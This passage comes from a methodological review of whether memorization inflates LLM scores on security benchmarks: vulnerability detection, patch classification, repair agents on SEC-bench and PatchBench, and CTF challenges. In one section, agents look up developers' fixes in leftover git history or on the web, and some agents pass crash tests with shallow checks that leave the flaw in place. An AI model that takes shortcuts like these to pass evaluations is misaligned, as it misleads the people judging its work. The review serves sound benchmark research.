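PrimeVul's split controls the code used in fine-tuning but not in pretraining, the much larger round of training on public text and code that comes first. PrimeVul's test functions come from public projects, so StarCoder2 could have trained on some of them before fine-tuning. GPT-4, which Ding and colleagues also tested, could have trained on them too, but it did no better than random guessing at telling vulnerable functions from their patched versions, so any exposure had not helped it much.

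### Java vulnerabilities sorted by each model's cutoff

To account for code a model could have seen in pretraining, the tester has to sort the test items separately for each model. *JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) does this for about 30,600 Java methods linked to 1,740 CVEs. One of its test sets contains 12,139 methods linked to CVEs from July 2023 onwards. For each model, Szolnoki and Antal label a method "risky" if its CVE came out before the model's cutoff and "clean" if it came out later.

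They then compared each model's F1 on the whole test with its F1 on the clean part. To save money, they ran the commercial and larger open models on a fixed sample of 200 methods:

| Model | Cutoff used | Risky share of the full test set | F1, all | F1, clean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 12% | 48.8 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 32% | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 44% | 30.2 | 28.6 |
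| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 59% | 44.4 | 48.0 |

In Szolnoki and Antal's table, F1 was higher on the clean methods for three of these four models and 1.6 points lower for DeepSeek-V3, though they write that all four improved. If memorization had raised the scores, F1 should be lower on the clean methods. They suggest that the risky methods may be harder, in which case the difference in difficulty could be hiding some benefit from memorization.

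Chance is at least as good an explanation. About 17% of the methods in the full collection are vulnerable. If the sample has the same share, it contains about 34 vulnerable methods, including about 14 in the part that is clean for Claude Sonnet 4. One more or one fewer correct answer would then move F1 by several points. F1 also depends on the share of vulnerable methods, so it can change when the tester removes the risky methods, even if the model is equally good at risky and clean methods.

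A method counts as "clean" if its CVE is new, even if its code is old. Most of the safe methods in the collection come from the same files or projects as the vulnerable ones, and many could have been public for years before the CVE. A model may therefore have seen the code of a "clean" method, though it is less likely to have seen the label.

### Kernel patches before and after 2024

*What Do They Fix?* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2025) makes a simpler comparison for DUALLM, a system that sorts Linux kernel security patches by the type of flaw they fix: use-after-free (the program uses memory it has already released), out-of-bounds access, or anything else. GPT-4-turbo first reads the patch and its description. If it finds no clear hint of the type, a smaller model that the researchers trained decides from the code.

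DUALLM correctly classified 87.9% of 868 patches from before 2024 and 82.1% of 78 patches from 2024, after GPT-4-turbo's cutoff. Li and colleagues conclude that the system works because of its design rather than memorized examples.

The 5.8-point drop is too uncertain to support that conclusion or its opposite. The system got 64 of the 78 newer patches right, and five more would have closed the gap. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 3 points on the newer patches to a loss of about 15.

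Memorization also can raise scores less here than in most vulnerability tests, because the input often contains the answer. GPT-4-turbo found a usable hint, such as a title that names the flaw, in 77% of the patches.

The smaller model further complicates the comparison because it had probably trained on many of the older test patches but none from 2024. Li and colleagues pretrained it on 1.1 million commits, the kernel's whole history up to version 6.0, released in 2022. They removed the test patches from its fine-tuning data but do not mention removing them from the pretraining data. The comparison therefore reflects both models' exposure to the test patches.

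### What "seen" means in CWE-Trace

*Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) reaches the strongest negative conclusion, that contamination gave models "no measurable advantage". Its benchmark, CWE-Trace, has the vulnerable and patched code for 417 Linux kernel CVEs, 314 from before 2025 and 103 from 2025. The conclusion rests mainly on a fine-tuning experiment, and a separate comparison by date is relevant to pretraining.

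The fine-tuning experiment used three open models and five vulnerability datasets, including Devign, PrimeVul and LineVul (a version of Big-Vul). A CVE counted as "seen" if it appeared in the fine-tuning data. If the models had memorized these CVEs, fine-tuning should have helped more on them than on the rest, but there was no consistent difference. Qwen3-4B, for example, improved by 33.2 points on seen CVEs and by 36.0 on the others after fine-tuning on LineVul. Most of that improvement came from the model answering more questions, since it had declined to answer most of them before fine-tuning.

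Zibaeirad and Vieira offer a good explanation. A dataset may list a CVE but include a different function from the one in the test, because dataset builders collect every function that a fixing commit touched. They checked eight of the seen CVEs in LineVul, and in all eight the vulnerable function was in the part held back from training. A shared CVE number is therefore a poor measure of whether a model was exposed to the tested code.

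However, their estimate that 84% of the 281 seen samples could not have helped is too high. By their count, 88 have the wrong flaw type and 49 come from LineVul, so the two groups contain at most 137 samples, or 49%. A sample with the wrong flaw type also still has the label "vulnerable", which is the label a detection test checks.

The comparison by date used eight models without fine-tuning. Their average accuracy was 44.3% on the older CVEs and 44.7% on those from 2025. Guessing would score 50%, but the models averaged less because declining to answer counted as an error. Most of the models gave the same answer for almost every sample. On the older CVEs, with no hint about the flaw type, DeepSeek-R1 called 96% of the vulnerable samples vulnerable but recognised only 4.5% of the patched ones as safe. GPT-4.1-mini did the reverse, calling only 5.7% of the vulnerable samples vulnerable and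 recognising 93.6% of the patched ones as safe.

This is fair evidence that these models had no useful memory of which versions were vulnerable, since they would otherwise have scored above chance on the older CVEs. But the result can't be extended to models that score well, because these scores, like those in some of the renaming tests, are too close to chance for memory to have inflated them much.

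### Triggering bugs from before and after the cutoff

Detection and classification need only a short answer, but *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can build a proof-of-concept input. It is much larger than the other benchmarks that use real bugs, with 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects. All were found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs programs on huge numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes.

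In the main task, the agent receives the vulnerable code and a description of the bug that GPT-4.1 rephrased from the commit message. It can run the program and revise its input any number of times. It succeeds if the input triggers a memory error in the unpatched version but not in the patched one. The best agents in the 2025 paper succeeded on about 20% of the bugs.

Wang and colleagues took 1,368 bugs from an existing collection that ends in July 2024. They added 139 newer ones, up to April 2025, partly to test for contamination, and report "no strong effect".

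That is plausible for this task. The agent already has a description of the bug, so remembering the CVE record would add little. Remembering the patch would help it understand the flaw, but the agent would still have to build a file that passes all the program's earlier checks. The original inputs are machine-made test files that, like the LibTIFF image, probably never entered the training data. CyberGym also has an easier level where the agent receives the patch. The increase in success at that level would give a rough upper limit on what perfect memory of a patch could add.

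"No strong effect" could still mean a moderate one. If the comparison is between the 139 newer bugs and the other 1,368, then for an agent that succeeds on 18% of them, it would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 10 points, more than half the agent's score. If a third of the agent's successes on the older bugs came from memory, the comparison would probably miss it.

### How a date split can mislead

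A date split measures inflation correctly only if the model saw none of the newer items and both groups are equally hard. Take a hypothetical model that has memorized 20% of the older items. It solves 90% of those and 40% of the rest, so it scores 50%, and its inflation is 10 points. The gap that a tester sees depends on the newer group:

| Newer items | Memorized | Solved without memory | Score | Apparent inflation |
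|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen and equally hard | 0% | 40% | 40% | 10 points |
| Partly seen | 10% | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| Unseen but harder | 0% | 30% | 30% | 20 points |
| Unseen but easier | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Models may have seen some of the newer items, because their training cutoffs are vague. Zibaeirad and Vieira list cutoffs such as "~2023". Qwen3's developers had published no cutoff, so they inferred "late 2024–early 2025", partly from its release date. Some of the CVEs from 2025 may therefore fall before that model's real cutoff. Companies can also update a model after its release, which is why Zibaeirad and Vieira used fixed copies of the open models.

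A CVE's date is also a poor guide to when its contents became public. Li and colleagues note that Linux kernel CVEs often appear weeks or months after the patch, and that many exploitable flaws never get a CVE. A model with a December cutoff could have trained on a November patch whose CVE came out in February. Sorting vulnerabilities by patch date would avoid this error.

The vulnerable code is usually older than its CVE. Dozono and colleagues suggest that a model may detect a new CVE because it trained on the flawed code years before anyone reported the flaw. Training on unlabelled code should help little by itself. It could help more if the developers copied the code from another project and that project had already fixed the flaw, because the model might have trained on the fix. Dozono and colleagues also point out that programmers now write much of their code with AI assistants, so new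 code may resemble the code that models trained on. This could raise scores on new code even if the models have not memorized the test items.

Newer flaws may be harder than older ones because earlier tools and reviewers have already found the easy ones, or because the code calls libraries absent from an older model's training data. They may also be easier, as Szolnoki and Antal suspect of their clean methods. Li and colleagues mention recent changes to the criteria for kernel CVEs, so their 78 patches from 2024 may be a different kind of sample from the 868 earlier ones. Live hacking competitions and newly discovered bugs give stronger assurance that the answers were not public, but they do not ensure that the new items match the old ones in difficulty.

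### How many vulnerabilities a comparison needs

Even a perfect split needs many items. Suppose a model's true success rate is *p*₁ on the older items and *p*₂ on the newer ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For rates of 50% and 45%, this is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 items in each group. CyberGym has 1,507 items in total. Rates of 20% and 15% would require about 900 in each group, and rates of 50% and 40% about 385.

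The same reasoning shows what the published comparisons could detect, treating each item as independent:

| Comparison | Items in each group | Observed fall | Fall it would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dozono and colleagues, public and private (average recall) | 100 and 35 | 22 points | 27 points |
| Dozono and colleagues, before and from 2023 (average recall) | 81 and 19 | 14 points | 34 points |
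| Li and colleagues, before and in 2024 (accuracy) | 868 and 78 | 5.8 points | 11 points |
| Zibaeirad and Vieira, before and in 2025 (average accuracy) | 628 and 206 | −0.4 points | 11 points |

None of them could reliably detect a 5-point inflation, so their null results do not rule it out. A small study can still find a significant difference when chance exaggerates the real one, so the statistically significant drops on the Teamscale code may overstate the true gap.

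Testers could deal with unequal difficulty by using two models with different cutoffs. Consider the vulnerabilities published between the two cutoffs, which only the model with the later cutoff could have seen, and those published after both. If *L* is the success rate of the model with the later cutoff and *E* that of the model with the earlier one, the effect of exposure is roughly

(*L*ᵦₑₜ𝓌ₑₑₙ − *L*ₐfₜₑᵣ) − (*E*ᵦₑₜ𝓌ₑₑₙ − *E*ₐfₜₑᵣ)

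If the vulnerabilities from one period are harder, both models should do worse on them, so comparing the models should largely cancel out the difference in difficulty. JavaVulBench contains enough material to try this comparison. Of its 12,139 test methods, 5,678 belong to CVEs published between the cutoffs of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 4,945 belong to CVEs published after both. Many of these methods share a CVE, so the number of independent items is smaller than these totals. Szolnoki and Antal ran the two models on only 200 of the methods.

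## Repair agents whose patches match the developers' own

Unlike a detection test, which produces only a verdict, a repair test produces a patch that testers can compare with the developers' own, which the model may have trained on. A close match suggests recall, but as with the completion probes, a model may also produce a short fix without having memorized it.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, made this comparison for current agents and estimated that about a quarter of their patches were memorized. The tasks came from SEC-bench, a benchmark that Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built from public vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. Each of its 300 tasks gives the agent a vulnerable project, a proof-of-concept input, build commands and a crash report. The report comes from a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory and lists the functions running at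 that moment (the crash stack). A patch passes if the program no longer crashes on that one input. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 97.3% of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 292 of them. (The older model behind Copilot was also called Codex.)

### How DiffBLEU measures similarity

Shen and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores comments and error messages but distinguishes adding a line from removing it. They adapted one from an existing measure for comparing code and called it DiffBLEU:

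DiffBLEU = 0.3·B + 0.3·K + 0.2·T + 0.2·F

Each term runs from 0 to 1:

- B is BLEU, a score from machine translation. It measures how many of the short runs of tokens in the agent's patch also occur in the developer patch.
- K is the same score with more weight on keywords such as `if` and `return`.
- T compares syntax trees, which represent how pieces of code nest inside each other. It covers the changed lines and the surrounding code that controls whether they run.
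- F compares data flow, meaning which definition of a variable supplies each later use.

Before calculating B and K, the program deletes comments and replaces literal values, such as the text of an error message, with placeholders. It also treats a token in an added line as different from the same token in a removed line.

A small invented example shows how much the wording still matters. Suppose the developers add the first line below and an agent adds the second, which does the same thing:

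```c
if (len >= max) return -1;
if (max <= len) return -1;
```

The developers' line contains eight of the agent's nine tokens, but only four of the eight pairs of adjacent tokens, two of the seven runs of three, and one of the six runs of four. BLEU is the geometric mean of these four fractions, about 0.38.

Shen and colleagues count a patch as memorized if its DiffBLEU is above 0.75. Perfect scores on T and F contribute only 0.4, so B and K must average more than 0.58 for the patch to count. A patch that fixes the flaw the way the developers did, but in different words, can therefore fall below the threshold.

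### A matching check in OpenEXR

OpenEXR is a library for image files used in film production. Its developers fixed OSS-Fuzz bug 42517450 by adding a boundary check that prints an error message if it fails. Codex added the same check in the same place, with the same control flow and return value. Its patch also had a new comment, a slightly different error message and a changed loop bound elsewhere in the code.

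Shen and colleagues present this pair as a sign of possible contamination. The agent could have recalled the developer patch and reworded it. But a boundary check is the usual repair for this sort of bug, and an agent can learn from the surrounding code which values to compare and what to return on failure. The changed loop bound is harder to explain as copying, since the developer patch does not change it.

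### Models alone and models inside agents

Shen and colleagues tested each model in two ways. Working alone, the model received the function or structure that the developer patch changes, together with macros from header files, and wrote a patch without running anything. Inside an agent, the same model could read the whole repository, run the crash input, and test and revise its patch. The table gives the share of patches above the 0.75 threshold:

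| Model | Alone | Inside an agent | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% | Codex |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% | Claude Code |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% | OpenHands |

On average the share rose from 11% to 25%. Shen and colleagues suggest that agents find more of the relevant code, which helps the model recall the fix. The model has the same memory in both settings, so the extra matches must come from what the agent can see and do. That could improve recall, but the same information would also make a fix the model worked out for itself more like the developers'. The repository shows which helper functions the project uses, how it reports errors and how neighbouring functions make similar checks.

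Testing a patch could also raise similarity, if working patches resemble the developers' more than failing ones do. Codex's 22.0% corresponds to 66 patches. If all 66 worked, 22.6% of its 292 working patches were above the threshold. If GPT-5.6 Sol working alone wrote working patches for 37% of the tasks, and failing patches never match, then at the same 22.6% rate its share above the threshold would be about 8.3%, as observed, with no difference in recall. Shen and colleagues give no pass rate for the models working alone, so their results cannot rule this out.

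The crash report also influences the patches. (The paper lists it as something only the agents had, but also says that every prompt included it.) Codex changed a function on the crash stack in 81% of its patches. The developers' fix was also on the crash stack in 208 of the 300 tasks, so an agent that starts from the crash report will often edit the same function. In the other 92 tasks the developers' fix was elsewhere, but 64% of the agent's patches still changed a function on the crash stack. Shen and colleagues do not report how many of the matching patches fall in each group, which would be informative because a close match outside the crash stack is harder to explain without recall.

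### Whether the agents could look up the fix

Agents could also have looked up some of the matching patches. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. They found that SEC-bench leaves each project's full git history in place, including the commit that fixed the bug, and lets its containers connect to the internet.

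They also showed how agents find and use existing fixes. In one run with the commit history left in, Claude Code had to repair bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous HTML from web content. The bug report mentioned an earlier issue, number 56, so the agent searched the history for that number, found a commit containing the change it needed, and followed it almost line by line. In another run, with web access on, the agent fetched the developers' fix for the Go package xz. Both patches passed every test, and anyone comparing them with the developers' patches would probably have counted them as memorized.

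Shen and colleagues turned off web search and browsing for the runs on their own benchmark. For the SEC-bench runs, they say only that they followed its setup, not whether they removed the git history. A model working alone had no repository to search, so looking up fixes would raise only the agents' shares, which would produce the same pattern as in the table. There is no evidence that the agents looked up fixes, but their command logs would show whether they had.

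### What the threshold was checked against

To validate DiffBLEU, Shen and colleagues compared it with human judgements of similarity. They had another model, Kimi K2.6, write patches for 100 old bugs. Three security researchers then judged, by majority vote, whether each patch was substantially similar to the developer patch, and Shen and colleagues used these judgements to set the threshold. On a second set of 100 bugs, the researchers judged every patch above the threshold to be similar, but only 1.1% of those below it.

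This shows that DiffBLEU detects similar patches, but nobody knew which of them the model had memorized. The check is also small. A rate of 1.1% implies one missed patch out of 87 to 95, which leaves at most 13 above the threshold if Kimi produced a patch for every bug. Even with no errors among those 13, the true error rate could be as high as about 20%.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify memorized training data, because the companies do not publish it. Their study, like the Copilot study, has no comparison with code from after the training cutoff. If a fifth of the agents' patches for newer bugs also scored above 0.75, recall would explain little of the result on SEC-bench.

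In *Well Begun is Half Done*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that their repair tool, LoopRepair, stopped the exploit in 27 of 40 older C and C++ vulnerabilities when running on GPT-4o-mini. They also tested it on five Java vulnerabilities fixed after that model's release, and it failed on one. Five bugs in a different language are too few to estimate the effect of memorization. Ye and colleagues also had no links to the developer patches for these five, so they could not check how similar LoopRepair's patches were to them.

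### How much recall could add to 97.3%

Even if every matching patch came from memory, the effect on Codex's score would probably be small. In the inflation formula, *c* would be 0.22, and *m* would be 1 if all 66 patches passed. Codex would then have passed 226 of the other 234 tasks, so *u* would be about 0.966 if the matching tasks were no harder than the rest. The inflation would be 0.22 × 0.034, or about 0.8 percentage points. Inflation could reach 22 points only if Codex would have failed all 66 tasks without memory, which is unlikely given that it passed almost all the others. The 0.8-point estimate leaves out any help from memory on patches below the threshold.

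SEC-bench's test is easy to pass without the developers' fix. One task uses CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. When a function call has many arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array. In one kind of assignment, the compiler checked for the wrong number and left the arguments unpacked, so the program later read an ordinary value as if it were the address of an array. The developers' public fix corrected the number in the compiler. The agent passed by adding a check at the point of the crash, in a different file. That check stopped the crash, but other operations could still trigger the flaw, and some inputs would now silently give wrong results.

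### Moving old bugs into newer code

To reduce recall from memory, Shen and colleagues built PatchBench, a benchmark of 213 tasks from 32 projects. They altered bugs from ARVO, a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities. This costs less than having experts write new bugs by hand, as the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge did.

They reversed each developer patch so that applying it would bring the flaw back, then searched the project's history for the newest version where this worked. The program had to compile, the original input had to cause the same error, and the developer patch had to stop it. If the surrounding lines had changed, their tool searched for a match using fewer of them, and it accepted a match only if it was the only one in the code.

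Moving a bug in this way changes the code around it but leaves the old patch usable, so Shen and colleagues also rewrote the code at the patch site. They renamed variables, changed the form of loops, swapped blocks and operands, and inserted confusing code. They also applied one larger rewrite to each changed piece of code, such as moving a condition into a new function. When a rewrite broke the program, they fixed it by hand. An agent that had memorized the developer patch could no longer apply it word for word, but remembering where the flaw was or how the fix worked could still help it.

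They then prepared a reference patch for each task by removing any unrelated changes from the developer patch, and dropped tasks whose developer patch missed the cause of the flaw. For example, the commit that ARVO listed as the fix for a flaw in the graphics library Skia only changed how the test program read its input, so the old input no longer caused a crash but the flaw remained. An agent that recalled this patch would pass a crash test without fixing the flaw.

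On PatchBench, the share of patches above the similarity threshold fell to 0.0% for Codex, 1.4% for Claude Code and 0.9% for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Shen and colleagues attribute the fall to reduced memorization, but their choice of tasks would also lower similarity. They kept only bugs that the developers had fixed outside the crash stack, while agents often patch code on the stack. About 40% of the agents' patches scored zero because they changed entirely different places from the reference patch. The reference patches were also rewritten to fit the altered code, so a fix recalled in its original form would look less similar to them.

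### Why the drop to 59.2% has another cause

Codex solved 59.2% of the PatchBench tasks and 97.3% of the SEC-bench tasks. PatchBench has a stricter standard for counting a task as solved, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of memory.

Shen and colleagues used fuzzing, the technique behind OSS-Fuzz, to find more inputs that trigger each flaw and harmless inputs that don't. A patch had to stop all the crashes found. On harmless inputs, the patched program had to run without new memory errors and give the same output as the program with the reference patch. It also had to pass the project's own tests. The results for Codex were:

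| Requirement | SEC-bench | PatchBench |
|---|---|---|
| No crash on the original input | 97.3% | 97.2% |
| No crash on any of the inputs found | Not reported | 81.7% |
| Normal behaviour preserved | Not reported | 70.9% |
| Both of the stricter requirements | Not reported | 59.2% |

The score barely changed on the one test that both benchmarks share. With this many tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 3 points either way. The small change fits the earlier estimate that recall adds little to the crash-test score, though the selected bugs may have been easier or harder to suppress than those in SEC-bench.

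Memory could matter more under the stricter requirements, because a recalled developer patch would usually meet them, while a simple check at the point of the crash often doesn't. Suppose Codex had memorized valid fixes for 22% of the tasks in a test and could solve 59% of the tasks without memory. Memory would then inflate its score by 0.22 × 0.41, or about 9 percentage points. To measure the actual inflation, testers would need to apply the stricter requirements to the same bugs in both their original and altered forms, but Shen and colleagues applied them only to the altered bugs.

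### Pointing a model to the wrong line

The wrong-line test gives a model a false location for the flaw and checks whether it still writes the developers' fix. Camporese and Massacci (2025), in *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands*, designed it for Vul4J and VJBench, two sets of real Java vulnerabilities with tests. Many repair studies tell the model exactly which lines are faulty, and some delete those lines and ask the model to fill the gap. A model that has memorized the fixed code can then succeed by reproducing it.

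Camporese and Massacci planned to give each model the whole function but move the mark showing the faulty line up or down by 2, 4 or 8 lines. If a model recalls the fix and ignores the mark, a large shift should not lower its success rate more than a small one. They chose a statistical test for equivalence because finding no difference in a small sample would not show that two success rates are the same.

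Camporese and Massacci's paper is a registered report, which sets out the hypotheses and analysis before the main experiment, and its only result is a single example with GPT-3.5. The example is a function that converts a list of objects to decimal numbers, and its flaw is a line that assumes every object is a number. When Camporese and Massacci marked the opening bracket four lines above that line, GPT-3.5 still wrote the developers' fix. They ask how this could happen without memorization.

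A likely explanation is that the function is only nine lines long and the unsafe assumption is its most suspicious part. A bracket can't contain a flaw, so it makes sense for a model to check the other lines. When the marked line was `return retval;` instead, which could plausibly be flawed, GPT-3.5 wrongly identified the flaw as returning an internal array that other code could change, and its patch failed. A model that had simply recalled the fix should have given it in both cases, since the prompt included the whole function each time.

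How strong the evidence is depends on how often a model without memory would succeed despite the wrong mark. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has memorized a particular fix, and that it produces a memorized fix 90% of the time. If it would otherwise find the fix only 5% of the time, a correct patch raises the probability of memorization to about 89%:

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89

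If the model would find the fix 60% of the time without having memorized it, the same result raises the probability of memorization only to 39%. The test is therefore more informative for weak models, or for long functions with several suspicious lines, than for a strong model reading a short function.

*PATCHEVAL* (2025) is a benchmark for repairing real vulnerabilities. The three best models it tested fixed an average of 46.3 vulnerabilities without line hints, 54.3 with precise hints and 42.7 with imprecise ones. They therefore made about a fifth fewer repairs with imprecise hints than with precise ones. Pure recall can't explain this difference, because it wouldn't depend on the hints. The remaining repairs could come from recall or from analysis of the rest of the code. *PATCHEVAL* also counts any successful repair, whether or not it matches the developers' fix.

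Placing wrong marks on unfamiliar vulnerabilities would give the test a baseline. Camporese and Massacci planned to include versions with renamed identifiers or altered control flow, although models may still recognise these. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes artificial vulnerabilities that could also be used. Researchers had generated thousands of candidates with a language model. About 4% failed Vul4J's security tests in the same way as the real flaws, and these cover 15 of the real vulnerabilities. The artificial flaws have no published patches of their own, but undoing one may restore the public, fixed code, which a model could also have memorized.

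### Patches that stop the crash but fail the developers' tests

Le and colleagues argue that recall cannot explain most of their results. They tested models on 112 public bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust projects. Besides the usual crash test, they ran the tests the developers had added with each fix. With Claude Opus 4.7, 90.2% of the patches stopped the crash, but only 60.7% passed the developers' tests. They reason that the two rates should be close if the model were mainly reproducing developer patches.

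For example, the `range()` function in PHP, a programming language for websites, crashed when one of its arguments was a list. The developers fixed how it checked its arguments' types. A more defensive patch could reject any pair of arguments that aren't both text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests, but the defensive one fails the developers' new test because it rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept.

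The argument rules out exact recall for some patches. Le and colleagues kept only bugs whose developer patch passed all the tests, so a faithful copy would pass too. With Opus 4.7, 33 of the 101 patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' tests, so they were not faithful copies, but the other 68 could be. If a quarter of all 112 patches were memorized, as Shen and colleagues estimate for SEC-bench, that would be 28, well below 68. The gap between stopping the crash and passing the developers' tests is therefore compatible with a good deal of memorization. A model could also remember where a flaw was and still write a defensive patch that fails those tests.

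Le and colleagues accept that memorization may have raised their overall success rates. Their main evidence comes from changing the test setup while keeping the model and bugs the same. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the C and C++ projects, the share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 72% to 92%. The share that passed the developers' tests rose from 28% to 36%, a gain of only two of the 25 bugs. The instructions did not describe the fixes, so these gains support the idea that agents in Shen and colleagues' study did better than models alone partly because they could check their work.

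Zhang, Zheng and Lou (2026) make a similar argument in *MPC-Patch-Bench* about software for secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result without revealing their data to each other. Their benchmark has 205 tasks from five public libraries. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed the functional tests on 22.9% of them, a rate the researchers consider far too low for recall to be the main explanation. They then checked the passing patches for leaks of private data and numerical errors, and rejected between 11% and 40% of them, depending on the model. They argue that copies of the developers' patches would have passed these checks.

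The low score limits how many fixes a model could have recalled, but it does not show whether the successes were recalled, because a model that had memorized a fifth of the patches and could solve nothing else would also score about 20%. A recalled patch would fit the exact state of the repository, as Zhang and colleagues point out it must, because each task uses the version of the code for which the developers wrote the patch. Zhang's team also wrote new problem descriptions for 163 of the tasks, but the model still received the original source files, which could be enough to prompt recall.

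The rejected patches are better evidence against memorization, provided that the developers' own patches pass the same checks. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many do. One of their rules rejects code that reveals private values inside a loop, and their example is a patch to `decrypt_model`, a function meant to reveal the model's values. The developers may well have written it the same way. Even if every rejected patch was original, 35 of Claude Opus 4.6's 43 passing patches also passed these checks, and any of those could have come from memory.

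The models solved 16% of the tasks whose developer patch had 1 to 10 lines, compared with 40% of those with 51 to 200 lines. Verbatim recall would more naturally produce the opposite pattern, because short patches should be the easiest to recall exactly. But the libraries differ in typical patch length and difficulty, so the comparison would be more convincing within a single library.

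## Archived capture-the-flag challenges compared with live competitions

A model that has memorized a developer patch must still fit it to the code and pass the tests, but an agent that remembers a CTF flag or finds it in a writeup can submit it without solving the challenge. Live competitions prevent both shortcuts, as long as the organisers write new challenges and nobody publishes a solution before the event ends.

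*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) ran the same agents on archived challenges and in live competitions. On average the agents solved 14.4% of the archived challenges and 6.3% of the live ones. Memorization would produce such a gap, but the gap could also arise because the live challenges were harder. Tests split by date have the same problem.

### The experiment

The archived challenges came from NYU CTF Bench, a collection of about 200 challenges from the 2017 to 2023 editions of CSAW, a student competition. Players have published writeups of many of them, and the benchmark's public software includes the flags. Lee and colleagues used 180 of the challenges, leaving out four they had used to develop their system and others with faults such as missing files.

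The live challenges came from five online competitions in July and August 2025: CubeCTF, UIUCTF, WWCTF, SekaiCTF and ScriptCTF. Each competition had between 16 and 55 challenges, and the published percentages are consistent with a total of 176.

Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' stated training cutoffs fall between April 2024 and early 2025, after every archived challenge and before every live one. Each model ran in two agents: EnIGMA, which gives the model interactive security tools such as a debugger, and D-CIPHER, which divides the work between a planner and executors. An agent had up to three attempts at each challenge, at about $3 each, and solved it if any attempt produced the flag.

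Lee and colleagues connected six combinations of model and agent to the competitions through a program that kept a separate record for each agent and passed on only the first correct flag for each challenge. Entering the combinations as six teams would have distorted the rankings, and sharing one account without the program would have shown each agent which challenges the others had already solved.

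| Model | Agent | Archived | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 10.6% | 5.1% |

Every combination did at least twice as well on the archived challenges. The six results are not independent, because all the agents faced the same challenges. But even if we count them as a single run, the gap of 8.2 percentage points is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of challenges.

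GPT-4.1 ranked first, Gemini second and Claude third on both the archived and live challenges. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that archived challenges can still rank models, although they inflate the scores. The evidence for a stable ranking is weak, because the live order is based on only 26, 22 and 18 solves out of 352 for each model, and a random ordering of three models would match the archived order one time in six.

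### How much memory the gap would require

If memorization explains the whole gap, the agents would have solved 6.3% of the archived challenges without it. If they also solved every challenge whose flag they had memorized, the inflation formula gives the memorized share of the archive as 0.082 / 0.937, or about 9%. That is about 16 of the 180 challenges, which is possible for a benchmark with public flags.

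A model that remembers only the method gains less, because it still has to carry the method out. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a writeup in the prompt helps. They had writeups for 150 of their 658 archived challenges and deleted the flags from the writeups. Six models solved an average of 168 challenges without writeups and 217 with them. If the writeups made no difference to the other 508 challenges, the 49 extra solves are a gain of about 33 percentage points on the 150 challenges that had writeups.

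At that rate, agents would need to remember the method for about a quarter of the challenges in NYU CTF Bench to explain the whole gap. This estimate is rough because Zhuo and colleagues used different challenges and mostly different models. A writeup in the prompt is also more complete than most models' memory of one.

### Whether the live challenges were harder

Lee and colleagues accept that they can't separate memorization from difficulty. As a check, they compared the weights given to each event by CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions. The weights average 31.6 for the archived competitions and 39.6 for the live ones, with wide overlap, and they conclude that the two sets are broadly comparable.

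CTFtime uses these weights to turn a team's place in an event into rating points. It derives them from participation, past placings and a community vote, so they reflect an event's standing as well as its difficulty. Each weight also covers a whole event, which may include both a ten-minute warm-up and a challenge that no team solves. The weight of CSAW's qualifying round fell from 59.0 in 2020 to 20.5 in 2021, though the challenges are unlikely to have become two-thirds easier in a year.

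Even within the archive, agents' success rates can differ widely between rounds with similar weights. Agents succeeded in 6.5% of their attempts at challenges from CSAW's qualifying rounds and 3.4% of their attempts at challenges from its finals. The ratio is almost the same as between the archived and live sets, although both rounds are old and public. In the five years for which both rounds have a weight, the finals' average weight is slightly lower than the qualifiers'. The finals may have fewer writeups to remember because fewer teams play in them, but harder challenges are the more obvious explanation.

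Solve rates on public benchmarks also differ by much more than a factor of two. In tests by Zhuo and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 85.7% of InterCode-CTF, 25.0% of Cybench and 16.7% of NYU CTF Bench. The high score on InterCode-CTF is unsurprising because it has high-school challenges. But the model also did better on Cybench than on NYU CTF Bench, even though Cybench draws on professional competitions and NYU CTF Bench on a university one.

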